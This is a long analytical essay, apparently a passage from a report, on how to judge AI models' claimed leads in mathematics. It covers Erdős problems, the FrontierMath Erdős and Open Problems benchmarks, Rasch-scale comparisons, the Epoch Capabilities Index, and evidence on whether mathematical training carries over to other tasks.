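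Forgotten papers like these make open problems a less reliable test. A model trained on the 1984 paper could reproduce its argument, and experts might take it for new. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case of this kind. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, the model gave an elegant proof of a lower bound, and the researchers then showed that the bound was exact. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 had not cited Alon's paper, although GPT-5 Pro found it when the researchers tried again.

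Bloom, Terence Tao and others have since begun recording failed literature searches on the site. If several models have looked for a published solution and found none, a seemingly new proof is less likely to have been published before. This risk is also lower for famous problems than for obscure ones, because specialists would probably have heard of a solution.

### What an announcement leaves out

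In 2026 AI systems produced clearly new results on famous problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the disproof as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, and credited Claude Fable 5 with the discovery. So the gains in mathematics extend beyond benchmarks and beyond a single company, but a few successes don't show how often a model can solve such problems.

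Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled tests and that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computation they used, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries competing models on the same problems. This gap matters most for judging which company is ahead, because when one company announces a proof, a rival's model may have failed at that problem or may never have been tried on it.

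Solved problems can look less impressive when many other attempts failed. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra, which it had not yet released. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get them, a success rate of about 2%. The rumour may be wrong, but without a count of attempts, readers could not tell whether Astra had succeeded ten times in 500 tries or ten times in 20.

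### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, and this time it disclosed much more. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it had tried about 4,000 open problems and reported solutions or progress on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is roughly 6% of the problems it tried. Most of the rest were special cases. By 10 October it had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which hardly changes the overall rate.

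OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. This average excludes failed attempts. OpenAI tried almost eleven problems for every one that yielded a result, so if the failures took as long, each result required about 32 hours in total. One of the biggest results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and presumably took far more computation than average.

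As for human help, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Mathematicians have to determine paper by paper how much each proof draws on earlier work.

The release did the least to close Adamczewski and Bloom's fifth gap. Outsiders could not run the internal model alongside a rival, so the 9% shows how capable OpenAI's model was but not how far ahead of rivals it was. The rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the difference does not show whether the model got better or worse unless the two sets of problems were about equally hard.

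### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to provide information that announcements leave out. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the website. For each one, a solution found by a person had to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Bloom had criticised people who treated the whole website as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems as significant as the chosen 68. Most of the 68 have received much attention in recent decades, so they are also unlikely to have forgotten solutions.

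The choice is personal, and the problems are not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea might solve several of them. Another three are versions of one question, whether the answer to a certain colouring problem is 5, 6 or 7.

A model receives each conjecture as a statement in Lean and must prove either it or its negation. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. When it submits a proof, a separate program called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the original statement, adds no assumptions, and passes when Lean's core checker runs it from the beginning. These checks block tricks such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

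A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved Problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved Problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Problem 126 concerns how many different primes must divide the sums formed by adding any n whole numbers in pairs. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the count is at least of the order of log n, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. The best of Astra's proofs raises it to the order of √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the minimum from about 14 primes to 1,000.

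Astra would have scored three instead of two if Adamczewski and Bloom had counted its disproof of Problem 1. They excluded it because it cost $405, more than the $300 limit. Astra could overspend because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. This gave Astra almost twice the intended budget, but it still did not resolve the other 65 conjectures.

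### The extra attempts

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all its attempts, the model solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Problem | Question | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subset sums of n whole numbers differ, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
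| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours, however close it is to needing only two? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Do the pairwise sums of n numbers have many more than log n prime factors? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Do enough edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as a growth rate in a certain problem about graphs? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

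The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. Epoch AI's 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed. GPT-5's repeated runs on Tiers 1–3 had shown a similar, nearly all-or-nothing pattern.

Only Astra had extra attempts, so its five out of 68 is not a benchmark score and can't be compared fairly with the other models' zeros. But the repeats make the original result more convincing. Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, so its two points were not luck. A rival that was equally reliable on those two problems would be very unlikely to fail both. It is still uncertain how far Astra leads on open problems in general, because only two problems separate the models.

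Multiple solutions to the same problem are further evidence against memorisation. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of Problem 126 also contain three. A model reproducing a memorised solution would probably give the same argument each time.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, which Epoch AI updates by hand. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. A quarter of the conjectures were solved within about two months, so a good number of them were within reach of some AI system. But 17 is the total for everyone who tried, with any budget and any amount of help, so it cannot be compared with Astra's two.

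### Why 3% and 98% can both be right

The same model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Both tests consist of research-level mathematics, but each Tier 4 problem has a solution known to whoever wrote it, while Bloom chose the Erdős conjectures because nobody had solved them. Tier 4 also requires only an answer, whereas FrontierMath Erdős requires a full proof in Lean.

The Rasch formula can roughly estimate the difference in difficulty between the two tests. Astra solved 40 Tier 4 problems and missed one, which puts its ability ln(40/1) = 3.7 units above the difficulty of the typical Tier 4 problem. It solved two Erdős conjectures and failed on 66, which puts its ability ln(66/2) = 3.5 units below the difficulty of the typical conjecture. The Erdős test is therefore about seven units harder, although some of that difference comes from the Lean requirement and the budget. The calculation also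 assumes that all problems within a test are equally hard, when in fact their difficulty varies.

Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 Tier 4 problems, which puts it 2.0 units above the typical Tier 4 problem. The formula then predicts how the two models would do on harder tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | 88% |
| Imaginary test, halfway between | 52% | 17% |
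| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 0.5% predicted, 0% measured |

At a rate of 0.5%, Fable would solve about a third of one problem on average, so zero was its most likely score even if it is only as far behind Astra as Tier 4 suggests. Astra would lead by about 35 points on the halfway test, though that figure is uncertain because its lead on Tier 4 could be luck. The same difference in ability would barely show on either of the real tests, because one is too easy for these models and the other is too hard.

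Astra's 98% on Tier 4 is accurate, because it solved 40 of the 41 problems. Its 3% on the Erdős conjectures doesn't suggest that it had memorised the Tier 4 answers, because a model that solved Tier 4 without memorised answers could also fail most of those much harder problems. The two scores show that a model can nearly complete a research-level benchmark and still be unable to solve most of the important problems that mathematicians are stuck on.

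### Open problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, uses ordinary programs instead of Lean to check answers. Its problems require objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetry described by a structure called the Mathieu group M₂₃. A program can quickly test any candidate, but no known method finds one that passes. If a problem requires infinitely many objects, the solver submits an algorithm, and the program tests it on large cases that nobody has solved.

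The pilot version had 14 problems, and Epoch AI asked the contributors to rate how significant a solution to each would be. The contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving each one. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. In first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the unsolved problems. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and stopped trying to solve it. Such a failure may reflect what the model has read about the problem more than its ability to solve it.

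Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the benchmark a "denominator" for AI's contributions, meaning a fixed list of worthwhile problems against which to count successes. It is less suitable for comparing models, because Epoch AI removes each problem once someone solves it. Most open problems don't fit the format, since they ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind, and in July 2026 it removed two because their checking programs were unreliable.

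### The cost of translation into Lean

Lean avoids most of these difficulties but adds work. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain, as Epoch AI explains. A model with $300 to spend could find the right argument for a conjecture and run out of money while translating it into Lean. The 3% may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability, and part of a gap between two models' scores may come from differences in their skill in Lean.

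A Lean proof also settles only the exact statement that someone wrote down. In an earlier project that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The system resolved nine statements, covering seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems. One of the other three used the word "density", which has several technical meanings, and the system proved the conjecture under one meaning and disproved it under another. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked or reviewed the statements to keep them close to what Erdős had asked.

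### Solved problems in later training data

Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it. As of 29 October, every model Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions appeared.

Epoch AI's plan to drop problems solved before a newer model's training ended would introduce a new bias, against older models such as Astra. If Epoch AI dropped all 17 solved conjectures, Astra's benchmark score on the remaining 51 would be zero, because both conjectures it solved would be gone. A newer model that solved two of the 51 would appear to lead Astra by two to zero, even if the models were equally good. Rerunning Astra would not remove this bias, since Astra has already failed repeatedly on most of the remaining problems. First Proof's organisers faced a similar bias when they screened out problems that particular models could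 solve. A set of new conjectures that neither model has tried would give a fairer comparison.

### New proofs from known methods

A model cannot copy a complete solution to an open problem, but it may solve one with only a small change to an existing argument. According to *About FrontierMath*, even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 applied known techniques. Quanta Magazine reports that the unit distance result used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Finding such a connection takes insight, but it doesn't require a new theory.

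Astra's solution to Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is a good example because the proof is short. A graph is a network of points joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. When k is 3, the only tree is two edges that meet at a point, and any graph with more than n/2 edges must contain two that meet.

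The proof counts one quantity in two ways. List the points of the graph in some order and count the edges at the first point. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the n! possible orders, and each edge touches two points, so if the graph has m edges, the total over all orders is 2m(n − 1)!. A step-by-step argument about the tree then shows that, if the graph does not contain it, the same total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

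2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

Counting something in two ways is a standard technique that mathematics students learn. Many mathematicians had worked on the conjecture and proved special cases, so finding the right quantity to count was evidently not routine. The proof is strong evidence that Astra can reason about unfamiliar problems in mathematics, and weaker evidence that it could develop a new theory when known methods are not enough.

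None of these tests measures whether a model can find a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. They also quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. A benchmark of open problems supplies the statements, so a model can score well without having to discover them.

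## Whether a lead in mathematics carries over to other tasks

A model with a real lead in mathematics may be no better than its rivals at other tasks, though AI companies often imply that it is. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes gains on tests like FrontierMath as "not a narrow skill, but stronger general reasoning and abstraction". It says the gains should also appear in coding, data analysis and experimental design, and links them to progress towards artificial general intelligence. According to the announcement, mathematics trains a model to follow many steps, keep quantities consistent and avoid small errors that compound, and simulations, statistics and forecasting require the same skills.

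A lead in mathematics could plausibly carry over to other tasks, but the evidence in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement hardly tests this. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3% of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, and that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It also described how GPT-5.2 Pro proved that, in a simple case involving the bell curve, more data reliably gives a better estimate. The proof is also mathematics, so it doesn't test other tasks. GPQA Diamond covers other subjects, but OpenAI may have trained the model on science as well, so the score may not reflect its mathematical ability. The announcement gives no scores for coding, data analysis or experimental design.

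### Why mathematics might be a special case

Because programs can check mathematical answers, a developer can reward a model for millions of correct ones without paying anyone to read them. Grading business plans or history essays on that scale would cost more. If models improve fastest where the reward is easiest to compute, a gain in mathematics may be weak evidence of a gain on tasks without an answer key.

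Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They are writing about AI research, not mathematics, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence is that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is an early result, and it doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability, because writing a paper also takes longer than solving a set problem and requires choosing a question. But answer-only mathematics is clearly verifiable, so if they are right, a lead in it is a poor guide to performance on open-ended tasks.

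The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a different reason for doubt in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI. A person working on a hard problem often needs an intermediate result they have never seen, and it takes a lot of reasoning to realise that such a result might exist and then prove it or find it. A model that has absorbed the literature may already know the result, so a problem that tests a person's reasoning can test mainly a model's knowledge. Litt thought that a person who could match the models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models of the time were not.

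Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, said this fitted Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's results on FrontierMath, in which creativity had mattered least. He said GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

Litt also described models' abilities as uneven within mathematics. They were good at inequalities, where they could write code to explore examples, and much weaker in algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. Litt guessed that developers could generate training data more easily for inequalities. If skill carries over so unevenly between two branches of mathematics, it probably doesn't carry over smoothly to law or management.

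But Litt thought the main obstacle to automating research in mathematics, as in other fields, was that models could not carry out tasks that take a person six months. He would not have been surprised if models that could manage software projects of that length also began to do good mathematical research. On this view, the ability to sustain long work is what carries over between subjects, and a test of separate problems measures little of it.

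Models have since advanced faster than Litt expected. In January he estimated that they could solve problems up to about contest level. By September he was explaining in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) why some AI results, including the solution to the unit distance problem, were impressive. He still thought models struggled with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

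### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

One way to find out whether a model's lead extends beyond mathematics is to combine its scores on many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the Rasch formula with the slope added. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well but soon runs out, while one with a shallow slope separates them less sharply over a wider range.

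Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores rather than setting it by hand. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a model tested only on the second can still be placed on the scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

How much an extra index point raises the expected score depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so two extra points raise an expected score of 50% to about 60%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same two points raise a score of 50% only to 54%.

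The estimates are also uncertain by several points. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a 90% range from 159.0 to 164.9. This range describes the model's position relative to the two fixed models. Two recent models may share some of that uncertainty, so overlapping ranges don't prove that the gap between the models is due to chance.

The formula gives each model a single number for capability. This assumes that one general ability lies behind all the scores, so the formula can't prove on its own that such an ability exists. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

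The mathematics and software versions of the index re-estimate a model's capability using only its scores in that subject, while keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. This model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

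Epoch AI scales these subject scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in other subjects. We would expect faster improvement in mathematics if it were unusually easy to train on. The scores can show only which models are better or worse at mathematics than their overall level would suggest.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models

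GPT-6 Astra came first in the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Astra's overall score includes its mathematics results, so its level on everything else must be below 166. The rest of its results would average a little under 165 if mathematics made up a quarter of the weight, and 164 if it made up a third. The real calculation is not a simple weighted average, but these figures show roughly how large the effect is. Fable 5.1's overall score is 164, so Astra's lead outside mathematics was probably small and may not have existed.

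The differences are modest compared with recent progress. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, Astra's overall lead over Fable 5.1 equaled less than two months of progress, and its deficit in software equaled about two and a half months.

Claude models have shown the opposite profile for some time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that they scored lower in mathematics than they did overall and higher in software, and that the software advantage had held across most generations. The mathematics gap may have been closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their overall scores. These comparisons are with other language models, so they don't mean that Claude models found mathematics harder than people would.

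The company ahead in mathematics was behind in software, which suggests that at least part of each lead is specific to its subject rather than a result of general reasoning. The reversal doesn't show whether the difference comes from training data, the choice of rewards or how each model works with tools.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) also found Astra and Fable 5.1 level overall, using a different collection of tests.

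| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 59% | 52% | 40% |

Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Astra also led AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, with 69%, against 67% for Grok 4.6 and 60% for Sol. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Astra's rating was about 90 points above Sol's. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Sol.

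Astra did worse than the older Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Its rating was about 45 points lower, so it would win only about 44% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took fewer steps on these tasks, averaging 24 compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. The drop may therefore come more from a tendency to stop early than from weaker reasoning, but customers would get worse results in either case.

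Astra improved on Sol, OpenAI's previous model, in many kinds of work, which fits OpenAI's view that its models are getting better in general. Its lead over Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, was much less broad. OpenAI could be right that a new model reasons better than its predecessor even if the new model's lead over a rival is mostly in mathematics.

### Whether benchmark scores share a common factor

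Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects and 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject, although a later passage on the same page swaps these two figures. Either way, the subject seems to matter less than one might expect.

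This looks like strong evidence for a general ability, but some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The other problem, as Epoch AI points out, is that newer models trained with more computation do better on almost everything. One of the benchmarks had results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. An invented example with two rival models from each of three years shows what this can hide.

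| Model | Year | Rank in mathematics | Rank in report writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2026 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2024 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 2024 | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median. But in every year, the model that was better at mathematics was worse at writing reports, so someone choosing between the two 2026 models for writing would be wrong to pick the one with the higher mathematics score. To judge a lead over a current rival, we need correlations among models released at about the same time, and those are likely to be weaker.

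Epoch AI's analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second pattern in the scores besides general capability, and Claude models stood apart on it. The analysis left open whether scores rise together because skills carry over between tasks or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once.

We cannot distinguish between those explanations using correlations. Pupils who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at French, but few people think that algebra lessons teach French. Similarly, a laboratory with more computing power, better data and better engineers can train a model that does well in both mathematics and coding, even if training in one does not improve performance in the other. A strong common factor would then reflect how laboratories have built their models so far. If a laboratory put most of its effort into mathematics, its models could stop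 following the pattern, and their mathematics scores would then overstate their ability at other tasks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, doesn't show whether a lead in mathematics carries over to other tasks either, because it fits every model and benchmark to one numerical scale from the start.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

The direct way to find out whether mathematical training helps with other tasks is to take one model, train it only on mathematics and compare its scores on other tasks before and after. Huan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*

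In one study, researchers first tested more than 20 open-weight, reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not improve as much on the other tasks. The researchers could not tell why from this comparison, because the models differed in their starting points, training data and training methods.

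Huan and colleagues trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some learned by imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained by imitation often lost some general abilities. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning preserved most of the model's existing knowledge.

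This is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's position, because the model and the subject stayed the same and only the training method differed. Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the method whose benefits spread to other tasks. The result also means that knowing a model was trained on mathematics isn't enough to predict how it will do on other tasks. Two models trained by different methods could reach the same mathematics score even if one had improved at other work and the other had become worse.

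How far a gain in mathematics carries over seems to depend on the other task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 training problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and working with tables. Models improved readily in mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved meaningfully in logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those subjects themselves. They suggest that the models' early training already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, which reinforcement learning in any subject could then draw out.

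If that is right, mathematical training should help with coding and scientific questions, two of the areas closest to those OpenAI named. It should help less with unfamiliar kinds of tasks, which matter most for general reasoning. The mystery puzzles in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment also suggest that gains can be narrow, since training raised scores on unseen puzzles of the same type but not on related detective puzzles.

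Cheng and colleagues studied six subjects, all with answers that a program could check, so their results do not show whether the benefit extends to the open-ended tasks that concern Kapoor and colleagues. Both teams also used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which are trained on many subjects at once. A commercial developer could run a closer test by training two copies of a model, one with the usual mathematics and one with the same amount of other material in its place.

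Even a positive result would not explain a lead over a rival, because every major developer trains its models on mathematics and so gets any general benefit. To gain a general lead this way, one developer would have to do much more of this training than the others or do it much better.

### Naming the tasks in advance

A claim about general reasoning has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and most claims about general reasoning leave some of this unspecified. The phenomenon needs a definition that lists the abilities it includes and excludes. The tasks have to represent that whole definition, not just the part that is easy to score. The metric needs a clear criterion for success. Anyone claiming a lead also has to name the rival model and the conditions under which both models run.

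OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement names three areas where improvement should appear, but it does not specify which tests would measure that improvement or how large it should be.

Companies should name the tests before they have the results. If two models are equally good and a company picks five unrelated tests in advance, its model will lead on all five only one time in 32, so a clean sweep would be fairly convincing evidence that the model is better. But if the company runs 20 tests and then publishes only five that its model won, the sweep means nothing, because an equally good model would win at least five of the 20 more than 99% of the time. Real tests also overlap in what they measure, so even on five tests picked in advance, a sweep by luck is more likely than one in 32.

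Selection of this kind needn't be deliberate. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had not given a score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of that test. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving out a GDPval score, but a reader who saw only the launch announcement would not have known about the drop.

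The tasks should be far enough from mathematics that training on problems with numerical answers could not directly prepare a model for them. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable choice. According to ARC Prize, a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves, decide what to aim for with few rewards to guide it, and then plan its actions and correct the plan as it goes. Anyone making the prediction would also have to name the harness, since Astra's two well-known scores on this test are 37 points apart.

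At least one of the tasks should have no answer key. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that new reasoning benchmarks could no longer be text-only, short, easy to grade and easier for human experts than for AI all at once. Giving up easy grading is expensive, but it is the only way to test the part of the claim that Kapoor and colleagues doubt. Specialists could grade legal advice, research plans or reports without knowing which model wrote them, much as First Proof's referees grade proofs.

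A lead in mathematics might also carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead on a broad collection of benchmarks and still fall short in a real job. The result doesn't show which of the top two models did the work better, and a test of a general lead would have to measure that.

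The prediction should also include the size of the expected lead. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra's 40 correct answers and Fable 5.1's 36 put them 1.7 units apart on the Rasch scale. If that whole difference reflected general ability, it should appear on other tests hard enough to separate the models. On Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5.1 scored 52%, the formula would predict about 86% for Astra, or about 72% if only half of the difference carried over. Astra scored 59%, which on the Rasch scale is a lead about a sixth as large as its lead in mathematics.

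That estimate is rough, because the Tier 4 lead could be partly luck and the two tests may have different slopes. Terminal-Bench is also only one test, and nobody chose it for this purpose beforehand. But the same calculation could be used to test the claim that Astra's mathematical lead reflects general reasoning. Someone who believes the claim could predict both models' scores on five tests that neither has taken, publish the predictions, and then have an independent group run the models.
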